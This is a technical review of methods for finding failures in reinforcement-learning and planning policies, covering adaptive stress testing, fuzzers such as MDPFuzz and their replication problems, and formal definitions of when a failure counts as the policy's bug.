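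Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had the system only as a compiled program that hides its internal state, so the adversary chooses the simulator's random seed at each step, which fixes the random events that follow. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same point, so the search never needs to read or restore the state.

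The search builds a tree of these choices. At each point it either tries a new random seed or picks the earlier one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

Here Q is the average reward that followed this choice, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the search has made this choice, and c is a constant. The square root grows while the search makes other choices, so the search eventually returns to this one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures and did so more efficiently.

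Lee and colleagues ran the tree search on 100 encounters between two aircraft. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. With the same computing time, plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters. Where the tree search found no near mid-air collision, it may have missed one or there may have been none to find.

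One three-aircraft failure exposed a real defect, which the developers already knew about and were working on. All three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction on how fast to climb, so they converged without separating vertically. In another failure, one aircraft had a second below it and a third closing in from above, and Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether any satisfactory way out existed. The search also found runs in which an aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as the two were about to pass, leaving too little time for any warning to help.

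The coordination failure had a likelihood density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the failure with the trapped aircraft. Ranking by likelihood put the real defect well ahead in this case, but it may not in others, because how often the environment produces such events doesn't determine whether another policy could have avoided the failure. Being hit from behind at a red light is a fairly common accident, and the driver in front can often do nothing about it. A policy that turns the wrong way in a rare kind of fog could have avoided failure by turning the other way. The ranking also depends on the accuracy of the environment model. Lee and colleagues note that sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because it leaves out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

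A differential version comes closer to testing avoidability by looking for runs where ACAS X fails and the older system, TCAS, does not. It found 28 such failures among 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting encounters, and 39 with the roles reversed. TCAS's success suggests that a collision was avoidable. But once the two systems act differently, the same random seed can produce different disturbances, so one system may have been luckier.

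### Starting from a known solution

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) first solves the task with a depth-first search, which tries actions until it reaches the goal and backs up whenever it runs into an unsafe state. The path that reaches the goal is the reference trace. A state on this path is a boundary state if the search had to back out of a state next to it. One wrong action in a boundary state can make failure certain.

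If actions have random outcomes, the search has to repeat them. The number of repetitions needed to see an outcome of probability p with confidence c is

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For an outcome with a probability of 0.1 and a confidence of 90 per cent, this gives 22.

Tappler and colleagues test a policy by replaying the reference trace up to a boundary state and then giving the policy control. They avoid starting from states where failure is already certain. The reference trace continues from the boundary state to the goal, so in a deterministic game it proves that the policy could have succeeded. In a game with randomness, it shows at least that success was possible.

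Tappler and colleagues tested policies for the video game *Super Mario Bros.* and checked whether Mario survived the next 40 steps. A policy that could only run fast or jump to the right failed in 10 per cent of these tests. A policy with a larger set of actions failed in about 38 per cent, even though it could have copied every action in the reference trace. They also ran tests that forced every possible combination of actions just before a boundary state. Some of these combinations may have put Mario in a position he could not survive, so failures in this group are weaker evidence against the policy.

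They then use fuzzing to measure performance. A genetic algorithm mutates the reference trace by inserting, removing, changing or adding actions, and favours traces that earn high rewards and visit new states. It keeps the best trace from each of 50 generations. The testers replay the beginning of one of these traces, let the policy take over, and compare its reward with what the rest of the trace would have earned.

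The reward that a known sequence of actions can earn is a lower bound on V*, so a policy that earns less on average from the same state has a bug. In the early part of the level, only the fully trained policy with the two simplest actions beat the fuzzed traces. Finding the reference trace took a few minutes on a laptop and fuzzing took a few hours, while training had taken several days on a cluster.

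### Random walks in planning tasks

In classical planning, the tester has an exact description of the task. Each action has conditions, effects and a cost, and its outcome is certain. A state counts as a bug here even if the policy reaches the goal from it, as long as a lower-cost route exists.

In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024) generate test states by random walks. The fuzzer starts with a pool that contains only the task's initial state. It repeatedly picks a state from the pool, takes up to five random steps and adds the final state to the pool. Every test state is therefore reachable by legal actions. The fuzzer also discards states it can show are dead ends, because no policy could reach the goal from them.

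A bias steers the walk. Before each step, the fuzzer scores every possible next state and chooses among them with probability proportional to the score. The simplest bias is the cost of the policy's run from that state, but a run may be expensive just because the goal is far away. Eisenhut and colleagues look for signs of wasted effort instead. For every pair of states on a run, with A before B, they compare the cost of the policy's path from A to B with an estimated distance h, and use the largest difference they find:

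- detour: path cost − h(A to B);
- loopiness: path cost − h(B to A);
- surface: path cost − (h(A to goal) − h(B to goal)).

Suppose a delivery robot takes eight steps from A to B through one-way corridors. The direct route takes three steps, and the way back from B to A takes one. The detour score is 8 − 3 = 5, and the loopiness score is 8 − 1 = 7. If A is ten steps from the goal and B is nine, the robot is only one step closer after eight steps, so the surface score is 8 − 1 = 7.

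If h were exact, a positive detour or surface score from a solvable state would prove a bug. Exact distances take a lot of computation, so the fuzzer normally estimates them by solving an easier version of the task in which actions never undo anything. A separate test oracle then checks which states in the pool are bugs. The table shows the percentage it confirmed for some of the tasks. ASNets and GNNs are two kinds of neural network policy.

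| Task and policy | Blind walk | Policy cost | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading aircraft parts (ASNets) | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| Woodworking (ASNets) | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
| Floor tiling (ASNets) | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Delivery (GNNs) | 18.2 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| Visiting every location (GNNs) | 41.3 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |

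At least one of the new biases beat both the blind walk and policy cost in 8 of 12 tasks with ASNets and 4 of 6 with GNNs, though often only slightly. Exact distances did not generally do much better than estimates, and Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would bring large gains.

The earlier paper *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023) introduced the surface bias and, under the name "loopiness", the detour bias. It also tested a bias that used only the estimated distance to the goal, which did no better than a blind walk. A useful bias apparently has to take account of what the policy does.

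These percentages leave out the cost of producing the test states. In Schuler and colleagues' version of the location-visiting task, 93 per cent of the detour bias's states were bugs, against 84 per cent for the blind walk. But the blind walk generated 96 states per task on average within the hour allowed, and the detour bias only 29. At those rates, the blind walk would have found about 80 bugs and the detour bias about 27. The bias is worth its cost mainly when checking a state is slow, and here the oracle had up to two hours for each pool. (Where actions have random outcomes, a fuzzer may need to look further ahead before choosing a step.)

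### What each method controls

Like MDPFuzz, methods that choose only the initial state miss failures that depend on events introduced midway through a run. Methods that control events can find these failures, but more of the failures they find may be unavoidable.

| Method | What the tester controls | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity testing | Initial state | Total reward, a description of behaviour, fixed randomness |
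| Tappler and colleagues | Initial state, reached by replaying actions | A simulator that can replay actions and recognise unsafe and goal states |
| Random walks in planning | Initial state, reached by legal actions | A full model of the task |
| Adaptive stress testing | Environment events, from a given initial state | Control of events or random seeds, and the likelihood of each event |
| STARLA | Initial state and changes during the run | Training runs, Q-values, action probabilities and a way to set the state |

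None of these methods needs the policy's weights. Zolfagharian and colleagues call STARLA "data-box" testing, meaning that it requires the training data but no access to the policy's internals. But it also uses the Q-values for every action, which a tester would not have if the supplier provided only the chosen action. Adaptive stress testing can work with only the chosen action, provided that the tester controls the simulator.

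## How well do these methods work, and does coverage guidance help?

Fuzzers usually find more failures than random testing in the same number of tests, though the margin varies a lot between tasks. There is little evidence that MDPFuzz's novelty score contributes to this advantage. When other researchers rebuilt the tool and removed the score, it found at least as many failures.

### The original evaluation

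Pang and colleagues tested five policies. For each one, they collected seeds for two hours and fuzzed for 12 hours, and they did this three times. The table gives the averages. In Coop Navi, three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. An imitation learning policy learns by copying an expert.

| Policy | Mutated tests | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
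| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.015% |

MDPFuzz found failures in every policy, but the evaluation did not include random testing. Its seed collection draws starting states at random, so it gives a rough idea of how random testing would have done. With the first CARLA policy, seed collection found one failure in two hours. At that rate, it would have found about six in 12 hours, compared with MDPFuzz's 162. But one failure is too few to estimate a rate from, and seed collection spent part of those two hours measuring sensitivity and density.

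To measure the effect of the novelty score, Pang and colleagues also ran MDPFuzz without it, keeping a mutant only if its reward was lower than its seed's. Starting from the same seeds, this version found far fewer failures. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of failures for the first four hours. The version without the score then ran out of seeds and stopped, while full MDPFuzz found 37 more failures over the next eight hours. It is odd that the seeds ran out, because the published algorithm never removes any from the pool.

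### Repeating the experiment

Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce these results with the released code and found several errors in it:

- In Coop Navi, the pool stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the run went on, so the pool filled up with final states, and mutating those led to very short runs.
- Also in Coop Navi, the code computed a nudged starting state for the sensitivity but then did not use it. With the first error fixed, every sensitivity would have been zero.
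- In BipedalWalker, the code skipped the lines that make sure a mutant differs from its seed. About 20 per cent of mutants were exact copies.
- The version without coverage existed only for BipedalWalker, and it still computed the densities before ignoring them.

The last of these may explain part of the original result. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing only the condition for keeping a mutant. If they did the same in their own experiment, the version without coverage would have spent as long computing densities as full MDPFuzz. That would have removed its speed advantage, but would not explain why that version fell so far behind.

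Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the errors, wrote the missing versions and ran both fuzzers for the original 12 hours, or 24 hours in CARLA. The version without coverage found more failures on all four tasks except CARLA. On the other three, it ran as many tests in under six hours as full MDPFuzz ran in 12. When the Coop Navi errors were left in, full MDPFuzz found more failures on that task, as in the original paper. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the errors were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

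They then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published algorithm and added random testing and three more tasks (Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi). Each method had a budget of 5,000 tests, including those used to collect seeds. The time spent on densities no longer mattered, so this was a fairer test of whether the score picks better seeds. The version without coverage found at least as many failures as full MDPFuzz on all seven tasks. It found 33 per cent more on CARLA and 175 per cent more on ACAS Xu, although its results on ACAS Xu varied widely between repetitions.

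A novelty score can make fuzzing less effective even when computing it takes no extra time. The score leads the fuzzer to keep mutants whose reward has not fallen, and these may be further from failure than the other seeds it could mutate.

The CARLA results differ between the two halves of the study. The corrected original code still capped the density ratios and updated the mixtures with only a fraction of the states, while the new implementation did neither. Mazouni and Gotlieb also ran each CARLA experiment only three times, so the difference may be due to chance.

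Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks and tied with it on Lunar Lander. To find out why, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the Lunar Lander policy from four million evenly spaced starting forces. It failed from about 0.5 per cent of them, and many of these failures were close together, with a dense region in one corner of the range. A fuzzer that mutates promising seeds should do well here, because it can move into the dense region and stay there, but neither fuzzer did. Mazouni and colleagues had earlier suspected that badly configured mixtures were holding MDPFuzz back on this task, but that can't be the whole reason, because the version without mixtures did no better.

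Even the advantage over random testing varies between studies. In the quality-diversity study, MDPFuzz found 27 per cent fewer failures than random testing on Taxi, but in the replicability study it found more. The same four researchers wrote both papers and used 5,000 tests in each.

Mazouni and Gotlieb also checked whether they had chosen bad settings. Changing the threshold between 0.01, 0.1 and 1 made little difference, because most densities were close to either zero or infinity. The score therefore mostly sorts runs into two groups instead of grading them. They also tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the update speed, and none was reliably better than the others. They advise against using MDPFuzz's coverage model, but say that other kinds of coverage guidance need further research.

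### Six methods on the same hardware

Kang and colleagues ran random testing and five fuzzers on three tasks, with 12 hours per campaign and five repetitions. They counted "unique crashes" after removing invalid tests. The table shows results for three of the methods and gives the standard deviation between repetitions as a percentage of the average.

| Task | Method | Tests | Unique crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
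|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 (±2.7%) | 0.91 |
| | MDPFuzz (updated) | 446,376 | 5,861 (±1.8%) | 1.31 |
| | Quality-diversity search | 453,012 | 5,455 (±1.6%) | 1.20 |
| BipedalWalker | Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 (±0.9%) | 1.81 |
| | MDPFuzz (updated) | 359,301 | 11,945 (±9.1%) | 3.32 |
| | Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 7,330 (±3.4%) | 5.56 |
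| CARLA | Random testing | 2,377 | 157 (±4.5%) | 6.61 |
| | MDPFuzz (updated) | 1,909 | 291 (±55.1%) | 15.19 |
| | Quality-diversity search | 2,175 | 195 (±68.2%) | 9.02 |

MDPFuzz has the highest average on every task. The other three fuzzers found far fewer crashes than random testing on the two simpler tasks. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes, the diffusion generator 1,050 and SeqDivFuzz 97.

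MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is more convincing on some tasks than others. It is large compared with the spread between repetitions on BipedalWalker, but on Mountain Car it is only 2 per cent, about the size of the spread. Kang and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant overall, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With only five pairs of runs per task, a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so they presumably pooled the three tasks. The result does not show that MDPFuzz beats random testing on each task.

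In CARLA, a campaign one standard deviation below MDPFuzz's average would find about 131 crashes, fewer than random testing's average of 157. Quality-diversity search's advantage over random testing is even less certain, because its average is only 38 crashes higher and its standard deviation is about 133. Kang and colleagues conclude from its second place in CARLA that guidance becomes critical as tasks get more complex, but CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz, which are also guided, found fewer crashes there than random testing did.

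### Does speed explain the ranking?

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed, but random testing was faster, so speed cannot explain why MDPFuzz beat it. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz ran 19 per cent fewer tests, but each was 1.84 times as likely to produce a crash, so it found 49 per cent more crashes overall (0.81 × 1.84 = 1.49). In CARLA, it ran 20 per cent fewer tests and crashed the policy 2.3 times as often. On Mountain Car, its higher crash rate per test barely made up for running 29 per cent fewer tests.

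Speed explains much of MDPFuzz's lead over the slower fuzzers. On Mountain Car, CureFuzz crashed the policy in 1.21 per cent of its tests, close to MDPFuzz's 1.31 per cent, but it ran only a fifth as many tests. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz ran 7,413 tests, about a fiftieth of MDPFuzz's total.

Speed also explains the weak result of quality-diversity search on BipedalWalker, where it had the highest crash rate per test. If each of the three methods in the table had run 131,919 tests at its average crash rate, random testing would have found about 2,400 crashes, MDPFuzz 4,400 and quality-diversity search 7,330. This is consistent with Mazouni and colleagues' finding that quality-diversity search beats random testing on this task. They gave each method the same number of tests, while Kang and colleagues gave each the same number of hours.

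The fairer budget depends on how slow the simulation is, since time spent choosing a test matters much less in CARLA than in BipedalWalker. Results under a time budget also depend heavily on the hardware and the code. In 12 hours on BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues ran 6,602 mutated tests, while Kang and colleagues ran 54 times as many with a tool of the same name.

### Was coverage switched on?

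The two comparisons may not conflict, because Kang and colleagues may have run MDPFuzz without its coverage model. Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against using that model, and two years later MDPFuzz came first out of six methods in Kang and colleagues' comparison. Kang and colleagues chose what they call the "updated version" because the replicability study had found that simpler heuristics often beat coverage. They presumably mean the package that came out of that study. According to *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the package can run with or without the coverage model's mixtures, so the term "updated version" doesn't show which mode they used.

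The test counts suggest that coverage guidance was turned off. In the replicability study, computing densities more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA. If that also held on Kang and colleagues' machine, MDPFuzz with coverage should have run fewer than about 220,000 BipedalWalker tests, half as many as random testing, but MDPFuzz ran 359,301. That is 19 per cent fewer than random testing, and the extra runs needed to measure sensitivity could easily account for the difference.

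Kang and colleagues also praise the tool's "lightweight exploration guidance," which they describe as driven by sensitivity. That description fits the version without coverage, although their summary of MDPFuzz still mentions the mixtures. Faster hardware or code might also have made the densities quick to compute, so the evidence is strong but indirect.

If coverage guidance was off, both studies found that a simple fuzzer guided by reward and sensitivity beats random testing on most tasks. If it was on, the comparison still would not show that coverage guidance helps, because it did not include the same fuzzer with coverage guidance off.

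The choice of version may also explain why CureFuzz did so badly. CureFuzz found substantially more failures than MDPFuzz, and more kinds of failure, according to He and colleagues. But they compared it with the slow version of MDPFuzz, which uses coverage guidance and is a much weaker baseline. They built their code on the original MDPFuzz repository, according to the *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ* on GitHub. Mazouni and Gotlieb later found the errors in that repository, and it is unclear whether those errors affected the comparison.

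### What counts as a unique crash?

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differs. They reason that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two different flaws, such as misjudging a distance and reacting late. This can happen, but they count crashes as if it always did. In tasks with continuous states, their rule therefore removes little more than exact repeats. If a Mountain Car policy fails from position −0.500, it will probably also fail from −0.501 and −0.502, and these count as three unique crashes.

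Counting unique crashes favours methods that stay near a failure they have already found. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* maps where several policies fail and finds that some failures fill solid blocks of the input range, while others are isolated points. Once a fuzzer reaches a block, most small mutations will produce another crash that counts as unique. MDPFuzz may therefore have a high crash rate because it finds new problems quickly, or because it keeps finding the same few.

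Kang and colleagues report that on Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed about one mutation on average to trigger a crash, although it ran 76 tests for each crash it found. The mutation figure probably means that most crashes were one mutation away from a starting seed. If so, long chains of gradually worsening seeds contributed little on this task.

Some of the totals also seem to have an upper limit unrelated to the policy. CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker, with a standard deviation of 0.0 per cent over five repetitions. If crashes occurred independently, a total of this size would normally vary by about 30. Kang and colleagues say that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so aggressively that the tools run out of them within four hours on Mountain Car and eight on BipedalWalker. A pool of 1,000 seeds, each dropped after its first crash, would produce exactly this result. On Mountain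 Car the two tools found 1,045 and 1,048 crashes, also close to 1,000, but those totals varied between repetitions.

The early stops also distort other figures for these tools. Dividing the full 12 hours by the number of tests gives CureFuzz an average of 0.50 seconds per Mountain Car test, but if it finished within four hours, the true average was at most 0.17. Its efficiency score is also too low. Kang and colleagues measure efficiency as the area under a curve of crashes found against time. Random testing scored 48,440 on BipedalWalker, close to the area expected if it found its 8,026 crashes at a steady rate over 12 hours (8,026 × 12 / 2), so the unit must be crashes times hours. CureFuzz had found all 1,045 of its Mountain Car crashes by the fourth hour, so the remaining eight hours alone should add 8,360 to its score. The published score is 943, so the calculation apparently leaves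 out the time after a fuzzer stops.

The same measure shows that the ranking depends on when the campaign ends. On BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search ended with fewer crashes than random testing but a larger area (54,275), so it must have led for much of the 12-hour campaign before random testing overtook it.

### Variety and overlap

To see how varied the crashes were, Kang and colleagues grouped similar ones and counted the groups, once based on the test inputs and once based on the trajectories.

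| Method | BipedalWalker inputs | BipedalWalker trajectories | CARLA inputs | CARLA trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Diffusion generator | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA, but they were also the least varied. Its 291 crashes fell into two groups of trajectories, while random testing's 157 fell into about six and SeqDivFuzz's 77 into about eight. Even two may be an overestimate, because the method for choosing the number of groups compares a crash's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and so needs at least two groups. MDPFuzz's crashes could therefore all be much alike, even though the method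 found two groups in every repetition.

Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern when they plotted the failures from their own experiments in two dimensions. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the failures found by random testing were widely scattered, while those found by the two fuzzers were concentrated in a few clusters.

Varied inputs do not guarantee varied behaviour. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied inputs on BipedalWalker, but its trajectories fell into only two groups. Kang and colleagues say that SeqDivFuzz excels at uncovering diverse crash behaviours. That fits its results in CARLA better, although the diffusion generator scored higher there. Some of these averages are also very unstable, with standard deviations above 70 per cent of the average for SeqDivFuzz's 8.0 on BipedalWalker and CureFuzz's 7.4 in CARLA.

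The groups are a better guide than the raw totals to how many separate problems a policy has, but an imperfect one. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes from two groups. In one group the robot became unstable at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it lost its balance at the back and fell backwards. These look like two different problems, but four crashes out of thousands are too few to show that the grouping usually works this well.

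They also compared the starting states from which each method produced crashes, and found almost no overlap between methods. They infer that the methods explore different regions, and recommend combining the methods. But if the comparison requires an exact match, there would be almost no overlap even between two repetitions of random testing. Each BipedalWalker input has 15 numbers. Even if each could take only five values, there would be about 30 billion possible inputs, and the largest campaign tried fewer than half a million. A fair check would compare the overlap between two methods with the overlap between two campaigns of the same method, or count how many groups of trajectories the methods share.

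A simpler way around the counting problem is to measure how many tests a method needs to find its first failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses this measure, and its method, PRT, needed less than half as many tests as random testing. Near-copies cannot inflate the result, and seed limits cannot cap it. The measure also suits well-trained policies, which may fail so rarely that finding one failure is already hard. Rewards give a fuzzer little help with such policies. In Cart-Pole, for example, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward does not show which run came closest to failing. But the measure does not count anything after the first failure, so a method that goes on to find ten different problems scores the same as one that finds the first problem ten times.

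## When is a failure the policy's fault?

All these counts treat failures alike, including any that no policy could have avoided. To exclude those, Steinmetz and colleagues give a formal definition of a bug. A state s is a bug in policy π if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

where V*(s) is again the best result that any policy can achieve from s. Because of the absolute value, the same formula works for rewards, where higher is better, and for costs, where lower is better.

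### One definition for several kinds of failure

The tester chooses what V measures. Steinmetz and colleagues, who work mainly in classical planning, give three versions:

- **Plan cost.** V is the total cost of the actions π takes to reach the goal, or infinity if it never gets there. The state is a bug if a cheaper route exists, or if π finds no route where there is one.
- **Reaching the goal.** V is 1 if π reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. The state is a bug if π fails and another policy would succeed.
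- **Avoiding failure.** V is 0 if the run meets a failure condition, such as a collision, and 1 if it does not. A bug here is an avoidable failure.

Suppose a delivery robot takes 12 steps where 9 would do. Its starting state is a bug with a gap of 3 if the tester measures plan cost, but not if the tester only asks whether the robot arrives. If someone has locked the robot in, no policy can reach the goal, so neither measure counts the state as a bug. (Both plan costs are then infinite, and the gap has to be read as zero.)

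The choice of test objective can reverse the verdict on a policy. In Gripper, a standard planning task in which a robot carries balls between rooms, Steinmetz and colleagues tested a neural network policy that reached the goal from every test state. It therefore had no goal-reaching bugs, yet their tools found a shorter plan for about 90 per cent of the states. They point out that the test need not use the objective the policy trained on. A driving policy may have learned to save time as well as to avoid collisions, but it can't be expected to take the fastest possible route from every state. Avoiding collisions is a "must-have", so it makes sense to test that separately.

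### Why a bug is a state and not an action

Steinmetz and colleagues reject the definition that π has a bug wherever it does something no optimal policy would do, although blaming an action might seem more natural. Their small counterexample has two states, s₁ and s₂. In each state, action b leads to the goal and action a leads to the other state. Actions have zero cost, and only reaching the goal matters.

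Taking a in either s₁ or s₂ does no harm by itself, because a policy can still take b in the other state. But a policy that takes a in both states goes back and forth between them forever, even though each of its choices belongs to some optimal policy.

Checking one step at a time cannot detect the loop. Under this policy, the value of each state equals the value of the next, so the only conditions are V(s₁) = V(s₂) and V(s₂) = V(s₁). The true value of 0 satisfies them, but so does 1, which would mean that the policy always succeeds. The problem disappears if every step is penalized, as in Mountain Car, because going through the other state is then worse than going straight to the goal.

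The value of an action also depends on which policy acts afterwards. *AeroRSI* (2026), which describes a way to train aerial navigation policies, gives an example in which the original policy crashed after an action, but a retrained policy completed the flight after the same action. In another case, a sharp turn left the aircraft about 6 metres behind the alternatives after two actions, but it led to a completed flight, while the alternatives all hit a palm tree.

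A drawback of defining bugs by states is that a bug shows only that something goes wrong later. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that turns a corner and, 27 steps later, accelerates towards a wall. Every state from the corner until then counts as a bug, even though the policy did nothing wrong at the corner.

### Safe states, faults and r-bugs

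To find the decision that did the damage, Jain and colleagues consider only safety. In their setting an action can have several possible outcomes, with no probabilities attached. They build up the definition of a fault as follows:

- A policy is safe in a state if none of its possible runs from there ever enters a forbidden state.
- A state is safe if at least one policy is safe in it.
- A state is a bug if it is safe but π is not safe in it.
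- A fault is a pair (s, π(s)) where s is safe, but at least one possible outcome of the action π(s) is an unsafe state.

A failure can be blamed on a single decision here because a policy that loops forever counts as safe, so the loop between s₁ and s₂ is no longer a problem. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in a forbidden one must cross from safe to unsafe, so it contains at least one fault. If every action has only one possible outcome, the run contains exactly one fault, since no action leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one. If outcomes are uncertain, a run may return to a safe state by chance and then cross again, so it can contain more than one fault.

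In Jain and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm identified at least one fault in 86 per cent of the failing runs, and there was almost always just one. Some of the other runs may have started in an unsafe state, or the search may have run out of time or memory.

Jain and colleagues also grade bugs by how much of the policy would have to change. A state is an r-bug if some safe policy disagrees with π at most r times on any run from that state. The limit applies to each run separately, so a repair can change one decision in one run and a different decision in another. A considerable share of the bugs in the experiments needed more than one changed decision in a run.

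Some bugs are not r-bugs for any finite r. For example, a robot might have to keep moving along a corridor with a hole at the right-hand end, under a policy that always steps right. The robot can stay out of the hole only by stepping left again and again, so no finite number of changed decisions is enough.

### A car and a pedestrian

A car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

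20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

A car that cannot swerve is travelling too fast to stop within 20 metres, even with brakes that act at once. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, every policy hits them. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as one from which every feasible path ends in a collision. Such a state does not count as a bug in the policy, because no other policy could avoid the crash from there.

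Now suppose the pedestrian is 40 metres away and the policy starts to brake only when the distance falls to 20 metres, so the car coasts for one second. If the policy decides every quarter of a second, the car covers 5 metres between decisions.

| Distance to pedestrian | Policy's decision | If the car braked now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Coast | Stops with 15 m to spare | Bug |
| 35 m | Coast | Stops with 10 m to spare | Bug |
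| 30 m | Coast | Stops with 5 m to spare | Bug |
| 25 m | Coast | Stops just in time | Bug, and the decision is the fault |
| 20 m | Brake | Needs 5 m more | Not a bug |

The first three decisions to coast are harmless, because braking at the next decision would still stop the car in time. The fault is the fourth decision, made after 15 metres of coasting, when the car has exactly the 25 metres it needs to stop but coasts again.

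This run has one fault, but changing one decision would not repair it. If the car brakes for one step at 25 metres, it slows to 18 m/s and is then 20.25 metres from the pedestrian. That is still more than 20 metres, so the policy goes back to coasting and the car hits the pedestrian. Changing two decisions stops the car in time, so the starting state is a 2-bug but not a 1-bug. If the policy made a decision every 0.05 seconds, the same repair would take six changes. Because r depends on the simulator's time step as well as on the policy, comparing it between simulators makes little sense.

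An unavoidable crash can also reveal a bug in the policy if the tester measures impact speed. From 20 metres, a car that brakes immediately hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s, while one that never brakes hits them at 20 m/s. No policy could have prevented the collision, but the second car's gap from the lowest achievable impact speed is about 11 m/s.

### Blame depends on the starting state

Suppose that the pedestrian in the first crash stepped out from behind a parked van when the car was 20 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. The crash was unavoidable by then, but the policy could have prevented it by slowing down a few seconds earlier, because a car travelling at 15 m/s needs only 14 metres to stop. If a fuzzer starts the run at 20 m/s with the pedestrian already in the road, the test can't show that the policy drives too fast, because the speed is set before the policy makes its first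 decision.

In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) calculate how slowly an automated car must pass parked vehicles to be able to stop for someone hidden behind them. The result depends on assumptions about reaction time, braking and how fast pedestrians move. Even without worst-case assumptions, they found that the car would have to slow down dramatically. They argue that developers should not decide alone which assumptions are acceptable.

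Under European rules, an automated vehicle is judged largely on what it does once a pedestrian starts crossing. According to Graubohm and colleagues, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires the vehicle to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is above a minimum that rises with the vehicle's speed, so a faster car is excused from more crashes. The regulation also requires "risk minimising behaviour" near hidden pedestrians, but does not specify what that means for speed.

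*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) replaces the comparison with V* with rules of conduct. A car boxed in by traffic can do nothing to guarantee that none of its neighbours will hit it, so the rules aim for the car never to be part of the cause of an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Graubohm and colleagues report that when a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, the rules clear the car of blame if it does not accelerate once the pedestrian is visible and its average speed from then until the impact is lower than the pedestrian's. A car could meet the second condition only by already driving slowly, perhaps at less than 10 km/h, so these rules do take its earlier speed into account.

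### What chance changes

Nobody knows whether a pedestrian is behind the van until one appears, so whether driving at 20 m/s is a bug depends on how the tester accounts for chance.

Jain and colleagues judge policies by the worst case, so a policy is unsafe if failure is possible at all. If a pedestrian might step out 20 metres ahead and the car could still have slowed down, driving on at 20 m/s is a bug, however unlikely the pedestrian is. But if pedestrians may step out at any distance, or any neighbouring car may swerve at any time, no policy can guarantee safety. Every state is then unsafe, so none counts as a bug, even when the policy drives recklessly. The tester therefore has to limit what the environment may do, much as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do with "reasonable" mistakes.

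The alternative is to compare averages. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 1,000, and that slowing from 20 m/s to 15 m/s for 60 metres adds one second to the trip. If V is the probability of avoiding a crash, driving at 20 m/s scores 0.999 and driving at 15 m/s scores 1, a gap of 0.001. If V is instead a reward that deducts 1 point per second and C points for a crash, slowing down is worthwhile only when C is above 1,000. With a smaller penalty, the policy that slows down counts as the faulty one, which is another reason to test safety separately from the training reward.

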